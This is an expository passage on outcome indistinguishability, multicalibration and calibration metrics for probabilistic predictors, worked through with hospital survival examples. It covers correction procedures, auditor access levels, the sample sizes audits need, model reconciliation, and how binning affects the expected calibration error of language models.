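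Tests at the lowest level can detect only errors in the predictor's average forecast for a group. For the test that accepts patients with small tumours who lived, the acceptance rates on real and simulated records differ by the size of the group times the error in its average forecast, or 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The same limit applies to more complicated tests. A test that accepts patients under 60 who lived and patients over 70 who died can tell real records from simulated ones only if the average forecast is wrong for at least one of these two age groups. Any test at this level can be described by two groups, the patients it accepts if they lived and the patients it accepts if they died. Dwork and colleagues define *multi-accuracy* as having the right average forecast in every group of a collection, and they prove that it is equivalent to OI at this level, provided the groups and the tests correspond.

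Forecasts can be correct on average but bad individually. Predictor D gives 0.9 to patients with small tumours. Of the 500 patients with large tumours, it gives 0.8 to those with even file numbers and 0.2 to those with odd ones, although half of each group lived. Its average forecast for large tumours is 0.5, which is correct, so D does as well as C on all three tests in the table.

An auditor who also has D's forecasts can use a test that accepts a record if the patient had a large tumour, received a forecast of 0.8 and lived. Half of the 250 patients with that tumour size and forecast lived, so the test accepts 12.5% of real records, but it accepts 20% of records simulated from D. The forecasts show directly how D divided the patients. Without them, the auditor could still have exposed D by comparing even and odd file numbers, but few people would think of doing so.

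Tests of this second kind correspond to multicalibration. Each test checks one slice of a group, and a predictor is multicalibrated if it is right on average in every slice of every group. Gopalan and Hu describe ordinary calibration in the same terms. If a test uses only the forecast and the outcome, with no description of the patient, a perfectly calibrated predictor's simulated records are indistinguishable from the real ones. If the records also show which of the chosen groups each patient belongs to, the predictor must be multicalibrated for this to hold.

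The tolerance ε must be very small for a pass to protect small groups. If a group contains 1% of patients, a test confined to that group can never show a gap above 0.01, even if the predictor gives every member a survival probability of 1 and they all die. The auditor needs ε = 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to guarantee that average forecasts are within 0.05 of the truth in every group with at least 10% of patients. For multicalibration with the same margin and ten possible forecasts, the theorem requires ε = 0.000025, because the smallest slice that counts contains one patient in 2,000.

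### Correcting a predictor until no test succeeds

It is not obvious that any practical predictor could satisfy thousands of overlapping requirements. Dwork and colleagues prove that one always exists by giving a procedure that builds it, which extends the earlier method of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues:

1. Start by giving everyone a probability of 1/2.
2. For each test in the set, work out Δ, the share of real records it accepts minus the share of simulated ones. If no Δ is larger than ε in either direction, stop.
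3. Otherwise, pick a test with a larger gap. Let δ(x) be 1 if this test accepts patient x only if she lived, −1 if it accepts her only if she died, and 0 if her outcome makes no difference.
4. Add (Δ/2) × δ(x) to each patient's forecast, keep the result between 0 and 1, and go back to step 2.

The procedure also works from other starting points. If the developer starts with A and uses the test for small tumours and survival, Δ is 0.1. The correction raises the forecast for patients with small tumours from 0.7 to 0.75 and leaves the other forecasts unchanged. Δ is then 0.075, so the same test leads to further corrections unless ε is larger than that.

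With many overlapping groups, correcting one can upset another. Raising the forecasts for small tumours might make them too high for patients over 70, for example, and the developer might seem likely to go round in circles. The proof rules this out by following the average squared distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities p*. The developer cannot observe this distance, but the proof only needs to show that it falls by at least a certain amount each time. A correction of (Δ/2) × δ reduces it by at least

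Δ × E[(p* − p)δ] − (Δ²/4) × E[δ²].

The expectation in the first term is exactly Δ, because the test accepts real and simulated records at different rates only through patients whose outcome affects whether it accepts. In the second term, δ² is at most 1. The distance therefore falls by at least Δ² − Δ²/4 = ¾Δ², which is more than ¾ε². Keeping the forecasts between 0 and 1 cannot move them farther from p*, which also lies in that range.

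If C's numbers are the true probabilities, A starts at a distance of 0.04, and the first correction reduces this to 0.03125. The fall of 0.00875 is a little more than the guaranteed 0.0075.

The procedure starts with a forecast of 1/2, which is never more than 1/2 from the truth, so the squared distance is at most 1/4 at the start. Each correction reduces it by at least ¾ε², and it cannot fall below zero, so there can be at most (1/4) / (¾ε²) = 1/(3ε²) corrections. This limit is 33 for a tolerance ε of 0.1 and 3,333 for 0.01, however many tests there are and however complicated nature is.

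The final predictor is also fairly small. To compute a forecast, it runs the tests that led to corrections and adds up the results. At the two lower levels of access, its size is therefore at most proportional to the size of a test divided by ε², however complicated the true probabilities are.

In practice the developer has to estimate each gap from a limited number of patients. Each correction affects which slices the developer examines next, so someone who keeps reusing the same data may end up fitting the predictions to chance patterns in it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore add random noise to the measurements, a technique from data privacy research that helps the results carry over to new patients. The number of patients they need grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles it. Rothblum, in *Indistinguishable Predictions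 and Multi-Group Fair Learning*, notes the same slow growth for OI with larger sets of tests. The number of patients depends much more strongly on the margin α. Halving α multiplies Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound on that number by about 45.

Computing time is another obstacle, because in general the developer has to search the whole collection for a group where the forecasts fail. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that multicalibration is about as hard as weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that does slightly better than chance on noisy data whenever some rule in a given family does clearly better. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time of any method must grow at least as fast as some power of the number of groups. Some collections have a structure that makes the search faster, but a developer cannot assume that theirs does.

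### A wrong model that no efficient test can refute

A small predictor can pass every test in the set even if nature is extremely complicated. In Dwork and colleagues' central example, nature is deterministic, with half of the patients certain to live and the other half certain to die, but no efficient procedure can tell from a patient's description which half they belong to with noticeably better than 50% success. In principle, this could happen if each description were encrypted with a secret key and the patient lived if the last binary digit of the result was 1 and died otherwise.

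A predictor that gives every patient a probability of 1/2 is off by 0.5 each time, the largest error a forecast of 1/2 can make. Yet no efficient test can refute it, because a successful test would let someone guess the outcomes better than chance. Suppose a test accepted real records ten percentage points more often than simulated ones. For each patient, someone could try the test with both possible outcomes. If it accepted only one, they would guess that outcome, and otherwise they would toss a coin. By the calculation in the previous proof, these guesses would be right 60% of the time, which contradicts the assumption that nobody can do noticeably better than 50%.

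Here a definite rule determines each patient's outcome from the description. Anyone with the key could predict every outcome and refute the forecast of 1/2 within a few patients. An auditor without the key is in the same position as if each patient's outcome had been set by a fair coin toss. The list of outcomes drawn from an urn poses a different obstacle, which no amount of computing power could overcome.

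Dwork and colleagues regard the forecast of 1/2 as the best understanding of nature that limited computing power allows. For example, nobody with similar limits could make much money by betting against it. But the result also shows that one can learn "an incorrect model that cannot be detected by efficient inspection", and they conclude that trying to recover nature's true laws from outcomes alone is futile.

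That conclusion is justified in general, since no method of inspection can guarantee finding the truth in every possible world, but it may still be possible to find the truth in a particular case. If tumour size decided who lived, a very simple test would reveal it. Unlike encryption, biology is not designed to hide its rules, though it may be complicated enough to look random to any test a hospital could run. When the predictions pass every test, the auditor cannot tell whether the remaining uncertainty comes from the patients or from the limits of the tests.

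### When richer descriptions arrive

A predictor that passes today may fail once the hospital collects more data on its patients. Suppose a new blood test divides the patients with large tumours into two equal groups, and 70% of those who test positive live, compared with 30% of those who test negative. C gives all of them a 0.5 probability of living. C may have satisfied every distinguisher available before the blood test existed, but the auditor can now use one that accepts records of patients who had a large tumour, tested positive and lived. It accepts 0.25 × 0.7 = 17.5% of real records but only 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5% of those simulated from C.

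Dwork and colleagues suggest that the developer add the new information to the descriptions, extend the set of tests and continue correcting the current predictor rather than start over. In this example, changing the prediction of 0.5 to 0.7 for one group and 0.3 for the other lowers the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.15.

The limit on the number of corrections still applies over the predictor's whole history. If p* is the true probability for each patient, whatever it depends on, every correction reduces the squared distance between the predictions and p* by at least ¾ε², whether or not the developer had the blood test at the time. With a tolerance of ε = 0.05, there can be at most 133 corrections in total, however many new measurements are added.

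But the corrections can end before the predictions reach p*. In the encrypted example, no corrections are made, the squared distance stays at 0.25, and more data of the same kind would not change this. A longer description may not help either if it leaves out what matters. Dwork and colleagues point out that a genome identifies nearly everyone uniquely but is not enough to determine whether someone can repay a loan.

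### Two models that disagree

Two predictors can pass every test in a chosen set and still give the same patient very different probabilities. One may have divided patients by age and the other by smoking, and each may be right on average in every group the auditor chose. This is the reference class problem again, and a doctor has no obvious reason to prefer either number.

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show that an auditor can test two models on the cases where they disagree. Suppose that for a tenth of all patients the first model gives a 0.8 probability of survival and the second gives 0.5. At most one can be right about the group's survival rate, which the auditor can measure even if no two patients in the group have the same description. If 60% survive, the first model's probabilities are 0.2 too high on average and the second's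 are 0.1 too low.

The next step is to correct the model with the larger error, by lowering the first model's forecasts in this group from 0.8 to 0.6. Its squared error over all cases then falls by the size of the group times the square of the correction:

0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004.

Correcting the first model from 0.8 to 0.6 lowers the expected squared error within the group from 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28 to 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The group is a tenth of all cases, so the overall error falls by 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004. The models now differ by 0.1 in this group. If that is still too much, correcting the second model from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the overall error by another 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001.

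The procedure separates the cases where the first model gives the higher probability from those where it gives the lower one, so that opposite disagreements cannot cancel out. If the models differ by more than ε on a fraction α of cases, at least half of those cases are on one side. The models' average forecasts for the cases on that side differ by more than ε, so at least one average is off by ε/2 or more. Correcting it reduces that model's squared error by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so after a limited number of corrections the models must agree to within ε on all but a fraction α of cases. Both models are then at least as accurate as they were at the start.

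The auditor needs new patients for this, whose outcomes neither model used in training. In a file of 1,000, the group in the example would contain 100 patients, of whom 60 lived. This is five standard deviations below what the first model implies and two above what the second implies, so the file clearly refutes the first model but gives only weak evidence against the second. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the guarantee for the whole process needs about 800,000 cases for agreement to within 0.1 on 95% of cases, compared with 2,000 to measure the average in a single group containing 5% of cases. Roth and colleagues call the amount of data remarkably small because it doesn't depend on how complicated the models or the descriptions are, but it would still be too much for most hospitals.

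Developers often find several equally accurate models that disagree about many people. Roth and colleagues attribute this to developers usually searching within a fixed family of models, such as decision trees of a certain depth. A corrected model can be more accurate than the originals because it may fall outside that family. They also propose attaching a reserve of outcome data to a published model so that anyone can challenge it by naming a group where its average forecast seems wrong. If the group is large enough and the error is real, the model is corrected. The number of challenges one reserve can support grows exponentially with its size.

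Two people who accept the same data and are willing to correct their models cannot keep giving very different probabilities to a large share of patients. Neither can defend a model merely by saying that nobody can observe a single patient's true probability, because comparing the model with a rival can reveal its errors across groups of patients.

The procedure guarantees that the two models will end up agreeing, not that their probabilities are true, as Roth and colleagues state. Even when both models give 0.6 to the group in the example, every outcome in it may have been fixed in advance. If two models both give 1/2 to everyone in the encrypted world, they already agree, so the procedure changes neither. Models that different companies have trained on similar data by similar methods could easily start out in agreement, since they may share the same mistakes. A third model that divides the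 patients differently could then force both original models to change.

Two models can also still disagree about some patients after they have been reconciled. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey, who is among the 1% of people for whom the models disagree, so their agreement about everyone else does not help him. The researchers suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts or using whichever forecast is more favourable to him, which is feasible for an institution because few people are in his position. Either policy might be fair to Kasey, but the outcome data do not determine which forecast is closer to his own probability, or whether either is close.

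## What more access and more computing power let an auditor refute, 2021 to 2026

So far, the medical board that Dwork and colleagues imagine has had only a file of patients, their outcomes and the program's stated probabilities. If the board can also query the program freely or read its code, it can run stronger tests on the same outcomes. Its own resources then limit what it can refute, because a program may fail a test that the board has no practical way of finding.

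### What queries add

Suppose the board suspects that the program handles age badly. For each of the 1,000 patients in the file, the board asks the program for a second forecast with the age raised by one year. For 100 patients, the forecast falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and 55 of them lived. A test that accepts patients who belong to this group and lived accepts 5.5% of the real records, compared with an expected 7% of records simulated from the program's original forecasts. The 55 survivors are more than three standard deviations below the expected 70, so if the board planned this test in advance, it can reject the program's probabilities for the group.

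The board used the queries only to decide which patients to group together. Those patients were already in the file, and a board that could reconstruct the program from its forecasts would not have needed the queries. In the theory, queries are valuable because they let a fast test use the program's own computing power.

### The size of a predictor that passes

At every level of access, the correction procedure from the previous section produces a predictor that passes, but the predictor's size varies with the level. Dwork and colleagues measure this size by the number of elementary logical operations in the predictor. Here s is the size of the largest test, ε is the tolerance, and O(1/ε²) means "at most a constant times 1/ε²".

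| What the tests use | Size of predictor that suffices |
|---|---|
| Descriptions, outcomes and stated probabilities | about s/ε² |
| Also up to q queries | s × q^O(1/ε²) |
| Also the code, with effort that grows with its length | doubly exponential in 1/ε² |

None of these sizes depends on how complicated nature is. They differ because each correction builds the successful test into the predictor. If the test uses only the file, a correction adds at most 3s operations. With ε = 0.1 there are at most 33 corrections, so the final predictor is at most about 100 times the size of a test.

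If the test queries the predictor, the new predictor needs a copy of the old one to answer each query. It runs the test twice, once for each possible outcome, and needs one more copy for the forecast it is correcting. A test with ten queries therefore requires 21 copies, so the predictor grows at least 21-fold with each correction. After 33 corrections, the bound on its size is about 5 × 10⁴³ times the size of a test.

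Access to the code makes this worse, because each correction lengthens the code that the next test reads. If a test's effort can grow as a fixed power of that length, each correction raises the predictor's size to a power instead of multiplying it. If each correction squares the size, for example, 33 corrections raise it to the power of about 8.6 billion. But if the tests' effort grows only with the square root of the code's length, a predictor of size about s/ε⁴ is enough to withstand them.

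### Using easy answers to check hard ones

The table lists predictor sizes that are enough to pass the tests, but a much smaller predictor might also pass. Dwork and colleagues prove that this is not always possible. They construct a case in which fast tests with query access to the predictor can reject every predictor that isn't far more powerful than the tests.

The proof uses cliques. In a network of acquaintances, a clique is a set of people who all know one another. Suppose Ann, Bob, Carl and Dana all know each other, and Eve knows only Ann and Bob. We can count the cliques of three by first counting, for each person, the pairs of their acquaintances who know each other. Ann and Bob have four pairs each, Carl and Dana have three each, and Eve has one. The total is 15, but this counts each clique three times, once for each member, so there are five cliques. In the same way, anyone who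 can get counts of cliques of nine can work out the number of cliques of ten. They ask how many cliques of nine there are among each person's acquaintances, add up the answers, and divide by ten.

Each case in the constructed world is a network with a level of difficulty, and its outcome is a yes-or-no answer that depends on the number of cliques of a certain size. A test compares the outcome with the right answer, which it can compute directly at the lowest level. At each higher level, it gets the right answer by querying the predictor about easier networks and combining the replies.

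This works only if the replies are reliable, and passing the earlier tests guarantees that they are. Suppose there are ten levels, each with 10% of the cases, and the tolerance is 0.001. Real outcomes always match the right answer, so the test for the lowest level accepts 10% of real records. To pass, the predictor must produce simulated outcomes that the test accepts at least 9.9% of the time, which means that they are right in 99% of the cases at that level. A forecast on the wrong side of 1/2 produces a wrong outcome at least half the time, so at most 2% of the forecasts can be on the wrong side. The auditor can then use the forecasts, rounded to 0 or 1, to check the next level, and so on to the top. (Even a few wrong replies could spoil a total, so the test replaces each question with several randomly chosen ones from which it can recover the answer.)

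A predictor that passes all ten tests must therefore be able to solve the hardest counting problem, though no test solves it on its own. A test takes roughly n³ steps for a network of n people, or a billion steps for 1,000 people. Checking every set of ten among 1,000 people would take about 2.6 × 10²³ steps.

There are faster ways to count cliques than looking at every set, so the theorem assumes that any method of counting cliques of size k, even a randomized one, takes at least n^(αk) steps for some fixed α above zero. This is plausible because a method whose exponent grew more slowly than k would refute a well-known conjecture about how hard it is to count the solutions of logical formulas. Dwork and colleagues also prove a version under a milder assumption, that no fast randomized method solves every problem in PSPACE. In that version, nature's rule takes exponential time to compute,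 and the tolerance has to shrink as the descriptions get longer.

### Whether auditors need query access

If the tests use only the file of past forecasts, there is always a predictor of size about s/ε² that passes, even in the clique example. Dwork and colleagues therefore see their theorem as a rigorous basis for giving auditors "at the very least" query access to predictors such as the risk scores that American courts use. The theorem shows that an auditor who can query a predictor can expose some that an auditor with the same computing power and only the file cannot.

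The recommendation is sensible, but the theorem is not the best reason for it. The auditor in the proof knows the exact rule behind every outcome and lacks only the time to apply it. A medical board has plenty of computing power but no rule for who survives. No one knows of a way to order patients from easy to hard so that forecasts for the easy ones would reveal the right answers for the hard ones. Fortnow and Vohra's factoring test had the same weakness when applied to weather forecasts.

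The theorem also assumes that the program answering the queries is the one that makes the real forecasts, which an auditor would have to establish separately. It doesn't settle whether an auditor should ask for the code. An auditor with the code can use it to answer its own queries, so the lower bound applies there too, but the theorem doesn't show that the code would let an auditor find anything that queries would miss.

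The test with the altered ages shows more simply why queries help. It found a group of patients that the board would have struggled to identify from the file, and it did so without any assumption about cliques.

### How many outcomes a list of tests needs

An auditor who runs many tests will see some large gaps by chance. Suppose the auditor fixes M tests in advance and wants to estimate the share of real records that each test accepts, for all of them at once. The auditor can generate as many simulated records as necessary from patients' descriptions and the program's forecasts, without observing any outcomes.

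For a single test and n independent patients, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed share is off by more than t to

2 × exp(−2nt²).

The chance that at least one of M tests is off by more than t is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is M times this. (This step is called a union bound, and it holds however much the tests overlap.) For 95% confidence, the auditor sets 2M × exp(−2nt²) = 0.05 and solves for n:

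n = ln(40M) / (2t²).

With a million tests and t = 0.02, this gives 17.5 / 0.0008, or about 22,000 outcomes.

| Number of tests | To within 0.05 | To within 0.02 | To within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 740 | 4,600 | 18,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,100 | 13,000 | 53,000 |
| 1 million | 3,500 | 22,000 | 88,000 |
| 1 billion | 4,900 | 31,000 | 120,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of outcomes, while going from a million tests to a billion adds less than half.

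The calculation holds only if the auditor fixed the tests before looking at the outcomes and the developer did not adjust the predictor to fit those outcomes. A developer who corrects a predictor step by step needs more data. For ε = 0.02 there could be 833 corrections, and using a new set of 22,000 patients for each would require about 18 million patients. Adding noise to the measurements, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues do, reduces that number.

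Counting tests also overstates how many outcomes are needed when many of the tests are nearly alike. For example, suppose each test accepts patients who lived and were below some age, with one test for every possible age. A classical inequality (due to Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz) shows that 4,600 outcomes are enough to estimate how often each of these tests accepts to within 0.02, the same number as for a single test. In *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) therefore replace the number of tests with a measure of their variety, called the fat-shattering dimension. Roughly, this is the largest number of patients that the tests can split in every possible way. They prove that it determines, up to powers of 1/ε, how many outcomes a developer needs to build a predictor that passes.

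Hu and colleagues also explain why a limited set of tests can be better than a general measure of accuracy. If a self-driving car's detector errs 1% of the time, all its errors could involve pedestrians and parked vehicles, and there may be too little data to make the overall rate much lower. Tests that concentrate on serious obstacles might need far less data. But if the auditor allowed every conceivable test, the largest gap would equal the average distance between the forecasts and the individual probabilities, and the impossibility results for single cases would apply again.

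### Finding the test that fails

Running a million tests on 22,000 patients takes 22 billion evaluations, which is easy for a computer. But suppose each description has 100 yes-or-no attributes and, for each attribute, a group may require a yes, require a no or accept either. That makes 3¹⁰⁰ groups, about 5 × 10⁴⁷. By the formula above, 142,000 outcomes would be enough to check them all to within 0.02. A large hospital system might have that many outcomes, but no computer could go through the groups one at a time.

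The auditor has to search more cleverly, by looking for a rule that predicts where the program errs. For general collections of groups, this learning problem is as hard for an auditor as it was for a developer looking for the next correction. When a search finds nothing, the program may be sound or the search may have been too weak. A success is much easier to interpret, because once someone names a group, the auditor can check that one claim to within 0.02 on 4,600 new patients.

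Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025) make a similar distinction for people who act on forecasts in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*. They ask whether the benefit a user expects from relying on a forecast matches the benefit the user gets. An auditor cannot feasibly search a rich class of possible users for the one whom the forecasts mislead most. For many classes, though, the auditor can check the users who come forward.

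Even a perfect search tool may not be enough to measure the multicalibration error of someone else's predictor. To define this error, add up the sizes of the gaps between forecasts and outcomes at all the values the predictor returns, separately for each group. The error is the largest of these sums. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives the auditor an optimisation oracle, a subroutine that takes cases with positive or negative weights and returns the group with the highest total. A gap counts whether the forecasts are too high or too low, but the oracle only adds up weights, so the auditor has to guess the direction of the gap at every value before running it. Trying every combination of directions takes 1,024 runs for ten values and about 10³⁰ for 100.

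Okoroafor proves that no fast method can closely approximate the error in general unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even when the subroutine is very fast. Yet a developer can use the same subroutine to train a multicalibrated predictor in a reasonable time. So for some collections of groups, building a good predictor is easier than measuring how good an existing one is.

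An auditor can get around this in two ways. The first is to measure the *swap* error, which allows a different group for each value, so 100 values need only 200 runs. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a predictor with a low swap error passes, but one with a high swap error may still have a low ordinary error. Alternatively, the auditor can use fewer than 400 runs to estimate the ordinary error to within a factor of ten, apart from a small sampling error.

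Training with the subroutine can also take more outcomes. Let d be the VC dimension of the groups, another measure of how many ways they can split patients. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, training takes d/ε³ outcomes with the subroutine and 1/ε³ + d/ε² if the developer can go through the groups one by one. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 outcomes compared with 11,000.

### Forecasts with many possible outcomes

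A diagnostic program may assign a probability to each of many diseases. It is fully calibrated if, among all patients given the same list of probabilities, each disease occurs at its listed probability. If the program rounds each probability to the nearest tenth, there are 66 possible lists for three diseases, 92,378 for ten and about 43 trillion for a hundred. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) proves that the number of outcomes needed to distinguish a perfectly calibrated predictor from one that is far from calibrated grows exponentially with the number of classes (here, diseases).

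Checking each disease separately takes little computation but misses important errors. In a medical version of the paper's example, a program forecasts heart attacks and lung clots for 300 patients, none of whom has both.

| Patients | Forecast: heart attack | Forecast: lung clot | Heart attacks | Lung clots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 30 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10 | 30 |

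Of the 200 patients with a 0.4 forecast of a heart attack, 80 had one, and the same is true of lung clots. The 0.1 forecasts also match the observed rates. But the first 100 patients have a 0.4 forecast for both conditions, so a doctor who adds the two numbers to decide whom to admit will give them an 80% chance of a serious condition, although all 100 have one.

An auditor could instead require calibration for every set of diseases. If the requirement uses sharp cut-offs, such as "all patients for whom the set's total probability is at least 0.8", checking it is as hard as finding the best weighted vote for classifying noisy data, and computer scientists expect no fast solution to that problem. Gopalan and colleagues replace the cut-offs with weights that change gradually with the forecast. An auditor can then check all the sets in time k^O(1/α), for k classes and a tolerance α. This is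 manageable when the tolerance is loose, but the exponent grows as the tolerance shrinks. They show that, under standard assumptions, no method can avoid some growth of this kind. In 2025, Gopalan and Hu still listed efficient and meaningful calibration for many classes and calibration for generative models as open problems.

### Forecasts as a basis for decisions

An auditor faces a similar difficulty with two-outcome forecasts when checking whether people can safely act on them. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies the most a user could gain, in any decision with limited stakes, by adjusting the forecasts before acting on them. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, no adjustment helps.

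If the user may adjust the forecasts in any way at all, no finite number of outcomes is enough to estimate the gain. This is true even if a small change in the original forecast can never produce a larger change in the adjusted one. The adjusted forecast can still move just above and below 0.5 any number of times as the original varies, and a user who acts only when it is at least 0.5 will switch between acting and not acting each time. The auditor would have to check every possible pattern of these switches.

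Allowing only adjustments that preserve the order of the forecasts does help. For example, someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 0.1 might do better with a threshold of 0.2, and an auditor can efficiently check whether any such shift would help. In general, the number of outcomes an auditor needs depends on the VC dimension of the yes-or-no rules that the adjustments can produce. That dimension is 1 for adjustments that preserve order and infinite for gentle ones.

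### What "passed the audit" has to name

A reader learns little from a program's pass unless the auditor names the tests, the access, the computing power and the tolerance. For example, a board could report that it fixed a million tests before it saw any outcomes, and that the tests used each patient's description, outcome and stated probability without querying the program. It could add that it ran all the tests on 22,000 patients whose outcomes the developer had not used, and that no test showed a gap above 0.03. By the calculation above, the board could then be 95% confident that no true gap is above 0.05.

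If the board used a learning algorithm to search for a failing test instead of running every test, it should name the algorithm and say how long it ran. Naming the groups can also take some care, because the collection a developer searched is not always the one the guarantee covers. Ye and Li (2026) show in *Multicalibration Boosting* that a predictor corrected with one collection of groups can end up calibrated on a much richer one, made up of combinations of the corrections.

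An audit's result depends on the auditor's access and the tolerance. Predictor D passes if the tests leave out its stated probabilities and fails if they include them. An audit with a tolerance of 0.05 cannot catch errors confined to one patient in twenty.

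## How many outcomes a verdict needs and which score it uses, 2019 to 2026

An auditor also has to specify which measure of calibration they use, because the choice affects both the verdict and the number of outcomes needed to reach it. The most common measure, the expected calibration error, is easy to compute for predictors A to D, which return only a few values. A program that gives one patient 0.7031 and the next 0.7032 is harder to check, because almost every forecast value occurs only once.

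### Grouping forecasts into bins

Suppose a program gives 1,000 patients 1,000 different forecasts, spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and every forecast is exactly right. Each forecast has only one outcome, so its observed frequency is 0 or 1. An auditor who computes the ECE directly from these data will get about 0.49, although the true ECE is zero.

The usual remedy is to group similar forecasts into *bins*. In each bin, the auditor compares the average forecast with the share of positive cases, and then averages the gaps:

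binned ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × | average forecast in bin − observed frequency in bin |.

Too few bins make the estimate too low, because forecasts that are too high can cancel others in the same bin that are too low. Too many bins make it too high. The frequency in a small bin differs from the forecast by chance, and since the formula counts every gap as positive, chance differences in separate bins cannot cancel. The perfectly calibrated program would show these errors on average:

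| Bins | Patients in each | Binned ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.49 |

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that this bias becomes negligible for a version that squares the gaps, if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of outcomes.

The choice of bins also matters for language models. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured the calibration of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. The forecast is the model's stated confidence, and the event is a correct answer. Going from 10 bins to 20 changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value. The model mostly stated a few values, such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin boundary could move a large share of the answers into another bin.

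Researchers use different rules to choose the bins. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts equal numbers of answers in each bin, so that none is nearly empty, and uses 11 bins for 1,000 questions. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Either rule is defensible if the auditor adopts it before seeing the results. If a model states only a few distinct values, the auditor can compare each value with the accuracy of the answers given that value, without using bins.

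### A tiny change that moves the ECE by a half

Even with unlimited data, a tiny change in forecasts can cause a large change in expected calibration error (ECE). Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) give an example in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*. There are two equally common kinds of case, and the event never happens in the first and always happens in the second. A predictor that gives 0.5 to both is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. If its forecasts change to 0.499 for the first kind and 0.501 for the second, the event frequencies at those values are 0 and 1, so the ECE jumps to 0.499.

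The new forecasts are slightly better, since each is closer to the actual outcome, and the Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.249. Binning does not solve the problem, because the result depends on the number of bins. An even number of equal-width bins puts a boundary at 0.5, which separates the two forecasts and gives a binned ECE of 0.499. With an odd number, both forecasts fall in the middle bin and the binned ECE is zero. Real cases are less extreme, but Błasiok and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which the number of bins could change which of two models seemed better calibrated.

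They propose instead measuring the *distance from calibration*, the average amount the forecasts would have to change to match the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. In the example, moving both forecasts to 0.5 makes them perfectly calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.001.

The distance is hard to compute directly, but the *smooth calibration error* is a practical substitute. The auditor gives each forecast p a weight w(p) between −1 and 1, and looks for the weights that make the average of

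w(p) × (y − p)

as large as possible. If the weights can be anything, the result is the ECE. In the example, a weight of −1 at 0.499 and 1 at 0.501 gives 0.499. For the smooth error, two weights may differ by no more than the forecasts themselves do, which here is 0.002. The largest possible average is then about 0.0005. As Gopalan and Hu explain, this restricts the auditor to distinguishers that respond gradually to the forecast, so rounding a forecast slightly can never change the verdict much.

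Neither measure determines exactly how far a predictor is from calibration. Suppose a program gives 500 patients a 0.4 chance of survival and another 500 a 0.6 chance, and half of each group live. If every patient really has a 50% chance and nothing in the descriptions separates patients with the same forecast, the only calibrated predictor gives everyone 0.5, and the distance is 0.1. But suppose the descriptions determine who lives. Then a calibrated predictor could move 50 survivors from 0.4 to 0.6 and 50 patients who died from 0.6 to 0.4, so that 200 of the 500 patients at 0.4 live and 300 of the 500 at 0.6 do. This changes 100 of the 1,000 forecasts by 0.2 each, so the distance is at most 0.02.

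The same forecasts and outcomes can arise at different distances from perfect calibration. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, ignoring constant factors, a measure based only on forecasts and outcomes cannot distinguish some distances d from d², such as 0.1 from 0.01. The smooth calibration error is as good as this limit allows, and is always between half and twice the smallest distance consistent with the forecasts and outcomes.

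An auditor who prefers binned ECE can still get a weak guarantee by adding the width of the widest bin, though binned ECE alone gives none. If ten bins of width 0.1 give an ECE of 0.03, some calibrated predictor is within 0.13 of the program's forecasts, apart from sampling error.

### How precisely a benchmark can measure ECE

In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) asks how precisely an auditor can estimate ECE from a limited number of questions. The precision depends on the number of questions m, the model's error rate ε, and a smoothness constant L. L limits how fast the gap between the model's accuracy and its confidence can change as confidence changes. Between confidences of 0.80 and 0.81, for example, the gap can change by at most 0.01 × L.

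Suppose the auditor uses B bins of equal width. The gap varies by at most L/B within a bin, which limits the error from cancellation. Chance adds an error of about √(εB/m). More bins reduce the former and increase the latter, and the two are equal when B = (L²m/ε)^(1/3). Each is then

(Lε/m)^(1/3).

Wang also argues that in the worst case no other method of estimating ECE can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. Because of the cube root, halving the error takes eight times as many questions.

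On the 14,042 questions of MMLU, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an error rate of 16%, and Wang estimated L at about 1.4. Wang's headline figure for the "calibration floor" is about 0.028, although the formula gives 0.025, with about 56 bins. The floor for accuracy is only 0.006. By the same formula, measuring ECE to within 0.01 would require about 224,000 questions. On TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions, the calibration floors for three models are between 0.093 and 0.139. Wang recommends treating two models as tied if their calibration differs by less than the floor.

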